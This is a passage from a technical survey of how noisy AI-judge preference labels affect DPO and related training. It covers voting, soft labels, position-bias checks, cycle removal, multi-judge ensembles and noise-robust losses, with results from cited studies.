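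The self-judge's rankings did more harm under a different training objective, which ranks all eight solutions and imitates the top one. The model scored 64.6% with random rankings but only 55.4% with the self-judge's. On these problems, the self-judge's rankings were negatively correlated with the strong judge's, with an average correlation of −0.20. The harm may have been smaller under DPO because it used only the best and worst of each eight solutions.

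### When the judge picks the best of many candidates

Many pipelines generate several answers and let the judge pick the best. How much this helps depends heavily on the judge, because the top-scoring of many candidates tends to be one the judge overrates. Kalisch, Seibold and colleagues (2026), in *Region-Normalized DPO for Medical Image Segmentation under Noisy Judges*, measured this effect on images, where they could check every choice against the ground truth.

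Their task was segmentation, in which a model produces a mask marking the pixels that belong to each organ. The base model learned from two labelled chest X-rays, then produced 32 candidate masks for each additional image. The judge was a second segmentation model, which scored each candidate by how much it overlapped with the judge's own mask. The weak judge was trained on three other labelled images and the strong judge on six. Kalisch and colleagues measured a mask's quality as the area it shares with the true mask divided by the total area the two cover, so a perfect score is 1. Before any further training, the base model scored 0.558.

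| Preferred mask, each paired with a random lower-ranked one | Weak judge, best / late in training | Strong judge, best / late in training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's top choice | 0.604 / 0.565 | 0.696 / 0.679 |
| A random candidate | 0.608 / 0.594 | 0.673 / 0.642 |

Always preferring the top choice gave better results with the strong judge, but with the weak judge it brought no advantage at the best point of training, and performance fell further afterward. The worst late result with the weak judge, 0.503, came from pairing the top choice with the model's own current mask. The figures for the best point of training come from test images and the late figures from validation images, so comparing rows is safer than comparing the two numbers within a cell. On heart scans, the late advantage of the top choice under a strong judge was even larger, at 0.695 against 0.595.

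This study's flip rates do not fit the conclusion that only the rate matters. With a better base model, trained on six X-rays, the weak and strong judges each misordered 20% of the pairs, but DPO reached 0.766 with the strong judge and 0.745 with the weak one. The strong judge made smaller errors, and its top choices improved on the model's own masks by twice as much as the weak judge's did. The flip rates are rough because the validation set had only 30 images, but the comparison shows that a flip rate does not measure how large the errors are or how much there is to learn from the correct pairs.

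Kalisch and colleagues traced the late decline to wrong pairs that have too much influence on training. During training with the weak judge, they added up the wrong pairs, weighting each by how wrong it was and how strongly DPO was acting on it, and found that the total grew as training went on.

Their remedy changes how much a pair counts. Standard DPO averages the log-probability of a mask over all the pixels in the image, but pixels on which the two masks agree cancel out. If R is the set of pixels on which they disagree and Ω is the whole image, then

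$$\Delta = \frac{|R|}{|\Omega|}\,\Delta^{R}$$

where Δ is the difference in log-probability that standard DPO uses and Δᴿ is the average difference per disputed pixel. For the same Δᴿ, two masks that disagree on 20% of the image produce a difference 20 times as large as two that disagree on 1%. One large misjudged pair can therefore outweigh many small correct ones. Region-normalized DPO uses Δᴿ directly, so the size of the disputed area no longer matters.

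With the weak judge and the weaker base model, this raised the best score from 0.604 to 0.631 and the late score from 0.565 to 0.619. It also helped when the true masks supplied every label, raising the score from 0.771 to 0.820, so much of its benefit must come from making better use of correctly labeled pairs, particularly those with small differences. Text has no exact equivalent of the disputed region, because two answers rarely line up word for word.

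Kalisch and colleagues also tried several values of β for standard DPO. On heart scans, raising β from 0.25 to 1.5 improved the best validation score with the weak judge from 0.521 to 0.556 and made no difference with the strong one. On chest X-rays with the weak judge, it hardly changed the score at the best learning rate but raised it from 0.526 to 0.556 at the highest. So a larger β does not reliably offset a poor judge. It seems to help most where training would otherwise move the model too far from its starting point, which is also the most likely explanation for the arithmetic experiment.

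### No direct test of judge temperature

None of these experiments changed the temperature of a real language-model judge, and no published study appears to have done so and then trained a model on the results. Such a study would label the same pairs with the same judge at several temperatures, train one model on each set of labels, and compare the models with an independent evaluator. Labelling 50,000 pairs at four temperatures would cost only $12,000 at the 6 cents per comparison that Lee and colleagues estimated for GPT-4.

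Several studies come close:

- *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) trained one model with DPO on labels from two different judges, GPT-4o and a specialized 32-billion-parameter model. The specialized judge's labels gave the better model.
- *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against judges that reason before they answer and judges that do not, and used a stronger judge as the standard for both.
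- *GOPO* (2026) reports win rates from an AI judge at three sampling temperatures, but only to compare models at matching points in their training. A reward model supplied the training signal.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) suggests that even a direct test of judge temperature could miss a moderate effect. It defined one judge model's preferences as the truth and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, using either that judge or one that was 80 to 85% accurate. The perfect judge did not reliably produce a higher win rate. How well each training run minimized its own loss predicted the win rate much better than the choice of judge did. A comparison of temperatures would therefore need several runs at each setting.

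Looking up a real judge's flip rate on Gao and colleagues' curve cannot replace such a test, mainly because the two rates measure different things. The curve uses the share of labels that are wrong, while repeated queries measure how often a judge departs from its own usual verdict.

Suppose a judge departs from its usual verdict in 10% of draws. If the usual verdict is right on 80% of pairs, these flips raise the noise rate from 20% to 26%, which would lower the win rate by less than 6 points on the curve. If it is right on only 58%, they raise the noise rate from 42% to 43.6%. That increase is about a quarter as large, but it would still lower the win rate by 3 to 5 points. A developer usually cannot tell which case applies, because the human labels used to check the judge also contain errors.

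The simulated judge also becomes perfect as γ approaches zero, whereas a real judge keeps its systematic errors. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), fixed differences between judges contributed roughly 100 times as much variance to scores on two benchmarks as random variation did. That ratio overstates the problem for preference pairs because a judge's overall severity cancels out within a pair, and because one of the benchmarks used a default judge temperature of 0.

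γ also doesn't correspond to a temperature setting on a real judge, because it divides reward gaps, not logits. Even within the simulation, the same γ of 0.9 gives 20% wrong labels on summaries and about 27% on dialogues. The simulated temperature noise affects pairs that are truly close in quality, whereas a real judge flips on pairs that it rates as close. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that two judges were unstable on largely different pairs.

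The curve may not apply to other models and data. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), DPO's win rate on Anthropic's dialogues fell only from 84.5% to 79.6% as the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 40%. If the unflipped labels were the original human ones, some were wrong before any flips. If a quarter were wrong, flipping 40% of the labels would bring the true noise rate to 45%, a rate at which Gao and colleagues' model had lost most of its gains.

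## Getting better labels from the same judge

A developer who has to keep a poor judge can still improve its labels before training. The developer can ask the judge the same question several times and combine the answers, use the judge's probabilities as labels instead of its verdicts, or discard doubtful pairs. These methods work well on errors that vary between queries but poorly on errors that the judge repeats.

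### Majority voting

Suppose that a judge picks the better of two answers with probability p on each independent draw. If the developer draws n verdicts, with n odd, and keeps the answer that wins most of them, the label is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{n-k}$$

| Chance that one verdict is right | 5 verdicts | 15 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 95% |
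| 55% | 59% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% |

The last row describes a pair on which the judge is usually wrong, such as the multiplication problem with a long incorrect answer. Fifteen votes make the wrong label almost certain. If the judge is right 70% of the time on four fifths of the pairs and 30% of the time on the rest, single verdicts are right 62% of the time. Five votes raise this to 70% and fifteen to 77%, but no number of votes can raise it above 80%, the share of pairs on which the judge's usual verdict is right.

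When a judge answers directly, voting has the same effect as lowering the temperature but takes more queries. As the number of votes at T = 1 grows, the majority converges on the verdict that a single query at T = 0 would almost always have given.

Voting is also a less effective use of queries than labelling new pairs, if new pairs are easy to generate and the model can generalize across them. Five votes reduce the noise on the 70% pairs from 30% to 16%. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, each label is then worth about 2.8 single verdicts but takes five queries. With fifteen votes, a label is worth about five single verdicts.

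### Averaging a judge's reasoning

Voting can help more when the judge reasons before it answers, because each sample may follow a different argument. Self-consistency, a technique first used on reasoning problems, samples several chains of reasoning and combines their conclusions. Lee and colleagues tried it on the Reddit summaries with their largest judge. They sampled 4 or 16 written rationales per pair, recorded the judge's probabilities for the two summaries after each rationale, and averaged those probabilities.

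| Rationales | Temperature | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

Averaging 16 rationales at T = 1 was 5.2 points worse than a single rationale at T = 0. With a test set of 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Results with 4 rationales and with 16 differed by at most 0.4 points. If unlucky draws had caused the drop, 16 samples would have reduced it more than 4 did. The small difference therefore suggests that the judge's average opinion moved away from the human one, which can happen when temperature changes the arguments a judge writes. Lee and colleagues suspect that the rationales written at higher temperature were worse, although they found no common pattern when they read them.

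The experiment includes no result for a single rationale at T = 1, so it does not separate the effect of averaging from the effect of raising the temperature. A single rationale at that temperature may well have done worse than sixteen. The result is therefore good evidence against raising this judge's temperature but weak evidence against voting. It also comes from pairs on which the human annotators were highly confident, where a judge's first argument is more likely to be right than on close pairs.

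Later work suggests not sampling verdicts at all. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the mean of a judge's distribution over verdicts matched human preferences better than its most probable verdict did. It also found that written reasoning often narrowed the distribution and made the judge worse. The paper measured the quality of the judgments but did not test what a model learns from them.

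A small increase in a judge's agreement with humans may considerably improve the model trained on its labels. Lee and colleagues trained one model on labels from a basic prompt, which agreed with humans 76.1% of the time, and another on labels from a detailed prompt with reasoning, which agreed 78.0%. Human evaluators preferred the second model's summaries in 59% of comparisons, or 55% after a correction for length. But the reward model used to train the second model was less accurate on held-out human preferences, at 74.2% against 77.9% for the first. With only two models to compare, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the higher agreement.

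### Training on the judge's probabilities

A developer who can read the judge's probabilities can train on soft labels and skip the sampled verdict. Wang (2025), in *ADPO*, gives a version of the DPO loss that accepts such labels. For one pair, it is

$$\ell = \log\left(1+e^{m}\right) - q\,m \;=\; -q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

where q is the judge's probability that answer 1 is better and m is again the margin between the model's implied rewards. With q = 1 this is ordinary DPO. With any other value, it equals the average DPO loss over an unlimited number of verdicts drawn from the same judge, so a single query does the work of an endless vote and keeps the strength of the preference as well.

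As with repeated verdicts, the slope of the loss is σ(m) − q. At the start of training, when m = 0, a label of 0.6 pushes the margin up with a force of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a hard label of 1. The push from the soft label stops when the margin reaches log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, while the push from the hard label never stops. If the judge is undecided, a soft label of 0.5 keeps the model at its reference, but a sampled verdict would push it in a random direction.

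When a judge answers directly, using soft labels removes the random flips that temperature causes. The label is exactly σ(Δ/T), so T only sets the scale of the target margins, which adjusting β can correct. A judge that reasons first still samples its argument, so its soft label depends on which argument it wrote.

### Overconfident judges

Soft labels are only as accurate as the judge's probabilities. Suppose a judge reports 95% on a group of pairs but is right on 70% of them. The loss is then minimized at a margin of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, while 70% accuracy justifies a margin of only log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If the judge exaggerates all its log-odds by the same factor of 3.5, either dividing its logits by 3.5 or multiplying β by 3.5 corrects for this. The factor is the kind of calibration temperature that *TUR-DPO* estimated from human labels.

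A single divisor can't correct a judge that is well calibrated on most pairs but overconfident whenever one answer is much longer. Rescaling also can't reverse a preference. If the judge gives the wrong answer a label of 0.95, rescaling might lower it to 0.7, which does less damage but still trains the model to prefer the wrong answer.

Reasoning before the verdict makes a judge more overconfident, because the written reasoning usually settles on an answer first, which pushes the probability of the verdict token close to 0 or 1. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *Constitutional AI*, an early Anthropic study that trained a model on AI feedback about harmlessness. When their judge answered directly, soft labels gave much better results than hard ones, and they suspected this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. When the judge reasoned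 first, they clamped its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so that a label of 0.99 became 0.6. Without the clamp, the trained model gave more extreme responses, and a looser clamp of 20% to 80% helped less.

In the DPO loss, clamping labels at 60% would cap the target margin for each pair at 0.41. Uniform flips at a rate of 40% impose the same cap, but they also rank the wrong answer first in many pairs, which clamping never does. However, clamping turns every confident verdict into 0.6, so training can no longer distinguish a clear preference from an overwhelming one.

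Wang compared soft and hard labels directly, and hard labels did better in 8 of 12 conditions. Small networks learned to choose the best of four artificial items whose rewards Wang had corrupted, for instance with outliers or flipped labels. The relevant comparison is between the two versions with a reference model, and the one with hard labels is ordinary DPO. *ADPO* reports improvements of 12% to 79%, but over a baseline without a reference model.

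| Type of corruption | Conditions won by hard labels | Largest lead for hard labels | Largest lead for soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed noise with outliers | 3 of 3 | 0.075 | – |
| Shift between training and test data | 2 of 3 | 0.026 | 0.047 |
| Flipped labels | 2 of 3 | 0.059 | 0.018 |
| Noise with very heavy tails | 1 of 3 | 0.028 | 0.075 |

The leads are differences in the average probability the network gave to the best item. Across all 12 conditions, that probability averaged 0.76 with hard labels and 0.75 with soft labels. Some of the individual gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

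Two features of the test probably favored hard labels. First, the measure favors confident predictions. A network that perfectly reproduces a correct soft label of 0.73 gives the better item a probability of only 0.73, while hard labels push that probability towards 1. Second, the soft labels came from the corrupted rewards, so a large outlier could produce a label near 1 for the wrong item. The experiment therefore tested badly calibrated soft labels. Wang notes that soft labels may do better when they reflect real disagreement between annotators.

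### Finer scores

Many judges score each answer separately, and whole-number scores discard information just as all-or-nothing verdicts do. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most probable score is 4 for both, so the pair is a tie, even though the average scores are 4.4 and 3.6.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, build their method on this average. They ask for a score out of 100 in place of the usual 5 and compute

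$$S = \sum_j s_j\,\frac{e^{\ell_j}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k}}$$

where ℓⱼ is the judge's logit for the score sⱼ. They then rescale the result to the original range. With Llama-3.1-70B as judge, the share of pairs on which the separate scores contradicted a direct comparison fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. Using the probabilities on the 5-point scale accounted for most of this, since it lowered the share to 17.1% without the finer scale.

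*TrustJudge* also includes a training test. Various language models answered 5,000 questions, and the judge's scores determined the preference pairs. Two models were then trained on those pairs with DPO. An AI evaluator compared each trained model's answers to 805 questions with those of a standard comparison model.

| Labels | Llama-3.1-8B: win rate | Length-controlled | Qwen2.5-7B: win rate | Length-controlled |
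|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 8.0% | 11.2% | 8.1% | 11.9% |
| Whole numbers, 1–5 | 20.9% | 19.1% | 15.1% | 16.8% |
| Averages on the 100-point scale | 24.2% | 20.5% | 18.8% | 18.5% |

Finer scores raised the win rate by 3.2 points for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen, compared with scores on a 5-point scale. Wang and colleagues give the Llama improvement over the 5-point scale as 16.2 points, but that is the improvement over the model before DPO. The gains shrink to 1.4 and 1.7 points in the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the evaluator's preference for long answers. These differences are small for a test of 805 questions, though both models improved. Training on finer scores may have taught the models the judge's preference for length more accurately, along with its other preferences.

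The method needs no extra queries, but it needs the probabilities of up to a hundred scores, and commercial services typically return only the few highest. Lee and colleagues used a similar average over scores from 1 to 10 as the reward during reinforcement learning. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those of a model trained on pairwise labels from the same small judge. Their approach also removed the separate reward model, which becomes outdated as the trained model changes, so the scoring method may explain only part of the improvement.

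### Asking in both orders

Swapping the two answers and asking the judge again exposes position bias. Suppose the judge's log-odds for the better answer are Δ + b when that answer comes first and Δ − b when it comes second. With Δ = 0.5 and b = 2, the judge picks the better answer with probability 92% when it comes first and 18% when it comes second. At temperature zero, the judge picks whichever answer comes first.

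The strictest remedy is to discard every pair on which the two verdicts differ. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* did this and kept 307 of its 382 pairs, a loss of 20%. The loss can be far greater with a small judge. In Lee and colleagues' summarization test, the largest version of PaLM 2 chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, the next on 21% and the smallest on 56%. At temperature zero, the filter removes every pair for which Δ is smaller than b in absolute value, so it discards the pairs that the judge rates closest.

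The filter also removes some temperature noise. If a judge has no position bias and is right 70% of the time on each draw, two verdicts agree on 58% of pairs, and 84% of the labels on those pairs are right. This is as accurate as a vote of five and takes about 3.4 queries per surviving pair. On pairs where the judge is right only 30% of the time, the filter also keeps 58%, but 84% of those labels are wrong. If a judge always prefers the longer answer, the filter keeps every pair.

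It is unclear how much this filter improves a trained model. The model in the speech study was trained on filtered pairs and had a high win rate, but the rest of its training also affected that rate.

Averaging the probabilities from the two orders takes the same two queries and keeps every pair. In the example above, the average is 55% for the better answer. It stays above 50% whenever Δ is positive, however strong the position bias. The bias still weakens the label, since an unbiased judge would have given 62%. Averaging the log-odds instead recovers the 62% exactly, provided the bias adds a constant to one answer's log-odds.

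Wang and colleagues add up each verdict's probability (win, loss or tie) over both orders and choose the verdict with the largest total. This raised agreement with human-checked labels from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 72.1% to 78.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. Their baseline recorded a tie whenever the two orders conflicted and counted it as an error if the reference named a winner, so some of the gain comes from calling fewer ties. Their DPO test used scores instead of these comparisons, so the effect of the comparisons on training remains unmeasured.

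### Removing preference cycles

When a prompt has three or more answers, the judge's verdicts can contradict each other even if it sees each pair only once. It may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several judges compare every pair of four answers to each prompt. The verdicts contained such a cycle for 5.0% of prompts with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

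Their method removes the verdicts that do not fit a single ranking:

1. The judge compares every pair of answers to a prompt, and each win becomes an arrow from the winner to the loser.
2. An algorithm builds a ranking. It moves answers with no losses to the front and answers with no wins to the back, then repeatedly picks the remaining answer with the most wins minus losses.
3. Arrows that run against the ranking are deleted.
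4. Each answer's reward is its wins minus its losses among the arrows that remain.

The rewards are used in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user queries and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

| Reward | Arena-Hard score (mean and standard deviation of five runs) |
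|---|---|
| None (before training) | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| Plain win rate, cycles included | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Cycles broken by deleting random arrows | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Cycles broken by reversing random arrows | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| Least-squares ranking from all verdicts | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Cycles removed by the method above | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

The gain of 1.3 points over plain win rates is about twice its standard error. In a second set of runs with the same judge prompt, the new method scored 51.8 and plain win rates scored 50.6. Both were about a point lower than before, but the gap was almost the same. The least-squares ranking, which deletes nothing, did nearly as well as the new method. Most of the benefit may therefore come from fitting one ranking to all the verdicts rather than from removing cycles.

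Cycles reveal only a minority of random errors. Suppose that the judge's usual verdicts rank A above B above C, and each verdict flips independently with probability f. A cycle appears if only the verdict on A and C flips, or if the other two flip and that one does not:

$$f(1-f)^2 + f^2(1-f) = f(1-f)$$

At f = 0.1, 27% of these three-answer groups contain at least one flipped verdict, but only 9% contain a cycle. If the true ranking is A, B, C, flipping only the verdict between A and B gives the ranking B, A, C, which is still consistent. Temperature most often flips verdicts between neighbors in the ranking, because they tend to be the closest in quality. With only three answers, a cycle also doesn't show which verdict is wrong, because every answer has one win and one loss.

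Larger groups of answers provide more evidence about which verdicts are wrong. In simulations by Liu and colleagues where about 20% of all verdicts were errors, errors made up 76% of the deleted verdicts with eight answers per prompt and 92% with twelve. But the number of comparisons grows quickly, from 6 for four answers to 28 for eight and 66 for twelve. The simulations also assumed that all errors are random. A judge that ranks answers by length never produces a cycle, so cycles can't reveal that bias. A cycle can also reflect a fair difference in criteria, for example when one answer is more accurate and another more creative.

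Asking the judge to declare more ties reduces cycles without any algorithm. Telling Qwen3-32B to call a tie when in doubt lowered the cycle rate from 6.7% to 2.3%, but its accuracy on a benchmark fell from 85.7% to 76.8%. A low cycle rate can therefore mean that the judge is calling ties instead of deciding difficult comparisons.

### Combining several judges

Querying the same judge repeatedly cannot correct a mistake it always makes, but adding other judges can, because they can outvote it. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. The gain disappears if all three make the same errors.

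In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of two judges during training. The judges rated single answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt, so the results concern scores, not preference pairs. The researchers used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions, with eight answers per prompt, and tested it on HealthBench, a medical test scored by an AI evaluator.

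| Judges during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.257 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged, large disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, large disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

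Averaging a good judge with a worse one gave a result between the two, well below the good judge alone. The result improved when Liu and colleagues dropped large disagreements. If two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, they replaced the answer's reward with its group's average, so that the answer had no effect on training. With Gemini and DeepSeek, this happened to about 5% of the answers. If those answers explain the rise from 0.307 to 0.347, large disagreements do harm far out of proportion to their number.

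The confidence weighting uses each judge's probabilities for the ratings 1 to 5. Each judge's average rating gets a weight of 1/(1 + variance). If one judge puts all its probability on 4 and another splits it evenly between 1 and 5, their weights are 1 and 0.2, and the combined rating is 3.8 instead of the unweighted 3.5. Gemini's service does not provide these probabilities, so the weighted combinations use GPT-4o-mini.

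The best combination beat the best of five single judges by 0.025 but used twice as many judge queries. GPT-4o-mini was also the HealthBench evaluator, so the model may have learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly. That cannot fully explain the gain, because training with GPT-4o-mini alone gave one of the weaker results. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with fixed correct answers, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference of less than one question on the half of the test that Liu and colleagues used.

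Dropping disagreements also leaves any bias that the judges share. Two judges that both favor length will rarely disagree about a long answer. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, 4% of the untrained model's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters. That share rose to 76% after training with DeepSeek as the only judge, and to 43% with GPT-4o-mini. Penalizing length directly worked better than collecting more judgments. For the model trained with GPT-4o-mini, the penalty cut the share of answers at the limit from 43% to 0.2% and raised the model's score from 0.296 to 0.314.

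## Training objectives that tolerate wrong labels

Better labelling leaves some errors, and a developer working from a finished dataset may be unable to query the judge again. The developer can still change the training loss so that wrong labels do less harm. The simplest such losses assume that every label has the same chance ε of being wrong. Newer methods estimate that chance for each pair from the model's own margins.

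### Losses that assume one flip rate

Let m be the model's margin in favor of the answer that the label names as the winner, so the ordinary DPO loss is −log σ(m). Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies label smoothing, a standard technique from image classification. It gives every pair the soft label 1 − ε:

$$\ell_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

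Robust DPO (rDPO), from Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the loss on the reversed label instead of adding it, then rescales the result:

$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Because of the minus sign, if a share ε of the labels on a pair is flipped at random, the average of this loss over the flips equals the DPO loss on the original labels.

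Suppose that a judge without flips would prefer the better of two answers 90% of the time, and that 20% of its verdicts are then reversed. The better answer now wins 74% of the labels. With unlimited labels on this pair, the losses lead to different margins:

| Training | Learned margin | Preference it implies |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no flips | 2.20 | 90% |
| DPO, 20% flips | 1.05 | 74% |
| cDPO, 20% flips, ε = 0.2 | 0.59 | 64% |
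| rDPO, 20% flips, ε = 0.2 | 2.20 | 90% |

The flips have already pulled the labels towards 50%, and smoothing pulls them further. This helps when the model would otherwise become too confident, for example because each pair has only one label. But smoothing doesn't undo the flips, whereas robust DPO recovers the original margin exactly.

Robust DPO has higher variance than DPO on labels without flips. With 100 labels on this pair, the standard error of the margin is about 0.81 rather than 0.33, so robust DPO needs about six times as many labels for the same precision. It also fails if at least 80 of the 100 labels favor the better answer, which happens about one time in ten, because the loss then has no minimum and the margin grows without limit. With ten labels, this happens half the time. With one label per pair, it always happens unless other pairs or early stopping limit the margin,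 and the gradient towards the label never fades to zero as it does in DPO.

IPO, the loss that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prefer to DPO, needs no flip rate. It gives the log-ratio a fixed target:

$$\ell_{\text{IPO}} = \left(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At β = 0.1 the target is 5, and the loss rises if training overshoots it. When labels on a pair conflict, the loss is lowest at a log-ratio of (p − ½)/β, where p is the share of labels that favor the first answer. In the example, this log-ratio is 4.0 without flips and 2.4 with them. Uniform flips at 20% shrink every target by a factor of 0.6, so lowering β from 0.1 to 0.06 restores them all. In DPO, changing β can similarly correct for temperature noise, but not for uniform flips, because they distort its margins unevenly.

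Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a corrected loss for reward models and another for DPO, and report that both outperform earlier methods without any clean labels.

### Why one flip rate misfits a warm judge

A judge sampled at a high temperature flips labels mostly on close pairs, so no single flip rate ε describes its errors. If the judge runs at γ = 2 and the developer wants the margins that a judge at γ = 1 would have produced, the last column gives the flip rate that would explain the difference on each pair.

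| Reward gap | Wanted margin | DPO | cDPO, ε = 0.2 | rDPO, ε = 0.2 | Flip rate that fits the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.80 | no limit | 15% |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 1.22 | no limit | 5% |

Robust DPO corrects too little on close pairs. On clear pairs it corrects so much that the margin has no finite target, because the judge is more reliable there than an overall flip rate of 20% allows. Conservative DPO compresses the clear pairs most, although their labels need the least correction. Plain DPO with half the usual β would give the right margin in every row. The standard loss with a well-chosen β therefore suits pure temperature noise better than either correction, although none of these methods removes the extra scatter in the labels.

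### A flip rate for each pair

Two earlier methods began to treat pairs differently. Dr. DPO, by Wu and colleagues, gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. In its usual setting, a pair's weight is proportional to σ(m), so a pair with a margin of −2, where the model disagrees with the label, counts about a seventh as much as a pair with a margin of 2. ROPO, by Liang and colleagues, learns a weight for each pair and filters out doubtful pairs, but it cannot reverse a label.

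Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate the flip rate itself. Their method, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), fits the labels with

$$\ell_{\text{FA-DPO}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

where εₓ is the estimated chance that the label on pair x is reversed. A logistic regression predicts εₓ from the pair's length, the probability that the model gives to the two answers, and the rewards that the model implies for them. For each property the regression receives the average over the two answers and the size of the difference.

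Even with the same ε for every pair, this loss behaves differently from robust DPO. The table shows, for ε = 0.2, how strongly one label pushes a model that already ranks the pair correctly by a margin of 4. A negative number means the push goes against the label.

| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Correct labels needed to balance one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.02 | 0.98 | 55 |
| cDPO | −0.18 | 0.78 | none suffice |
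| rDPO | 0.35 | 1.32 | 3.7 |
| FA-DPO | 0.01 | 0.05 | 3.7 |

Robust DPO reduces plain DPO's imbalance by strengthening every label. FA-DPO reaches the same balance by weakening the flipped label, which produces much smaller random swings. In FA-DPO, a label has no effect if εₓ is 0.5, and above 0.5 the model is trained towards the opposite answer.

Training begins with a warm-up phase that fits the flip model using what the language model has learned early in training, since networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize individual errors. Training then alternates between the two models, with 20 or 50 batches for each. The warm-up matters because a poorly trained flip model cannot guide the language model. On one dataset with 20% of labels flipped, win rates were 70 to 83% with the warm-up and 53 to 77% without it.

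Xu and colleagues prove that if the estimated flip rates are right, the method learns what it would have learned from clean labels. They also prove that the flip model converges quickly if the language model already has the right preferences. Each proof assumes that the other model is correct, so together they do not show that the two models will become accurate if both start out inaccurate.

Their tests are unusual because the label flips follow a pattern. A randomly initialized logistic model scored each pair on features like those above, and the researchers reversed the label of every pair whose score passed a threshold. They gave FA-DPO's own flip model only length as input, so that it would not match the source of the errors exactly. The table gives results for Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings. Accuracy is the share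 of unaltered test pairs that the trained model ranks as labelled. Win rate compares the trained model with the model before preference training, using DeepSeek-V3 as evaluator.

| Flipped labels | DPO: accuracy / win rate | cDPO: accuracy / win rate | FA-DPO: accuracy / win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% / 67.0% | 67.2% / 66.7% | 73.1% / 66.9% |
| 20% | 58.6% / 56.4% | 59.0% / 66.1% | 69.8% / 66.9% |
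| 40% | 51.9% / 64.4% | 53.9% / 67.1% | 70.8% / 69.8% |

FA-DPO's accuracy barely drops, while DPO's falls almost to chance. The win rates are weaker evidence for FA-DPO, because DPO's win rate is higher with 40% of labels flipped than with 20%, and FA-DPO leads cDPO by at most 3 points, on only 1,000 prompts. With GPT-4o as evaluator and 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO's advantage was larger for Llama-3.1-8B (68.5%, against 56.1% for DPO) and Mistral-7B (59.0% against 35.4%).

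The differences were largest on HH-Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogues in which better answers replace the original chosen ones. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate from 87% to 34%, while FA-DPO stayed at 89%. Flips are relatively easy to detect in this dataset because the chosen and rejected answers differ so clearly that DPO ranks 99% of the pairs correctly when no labels are flipped.

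### Keep, reverse or neutralize

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) handles wrong labels without a separate flip model. The method, Posterior Label Correction DPO, standardizes each pair's margin by subtracting the recent average and dividing by the recent standard deviation. It uses the result, z, to compute three weights that sum to one. The weights set how much to train on the stated label, on the reversed label, and towards a margin of zero, which treats the pair as a tie.

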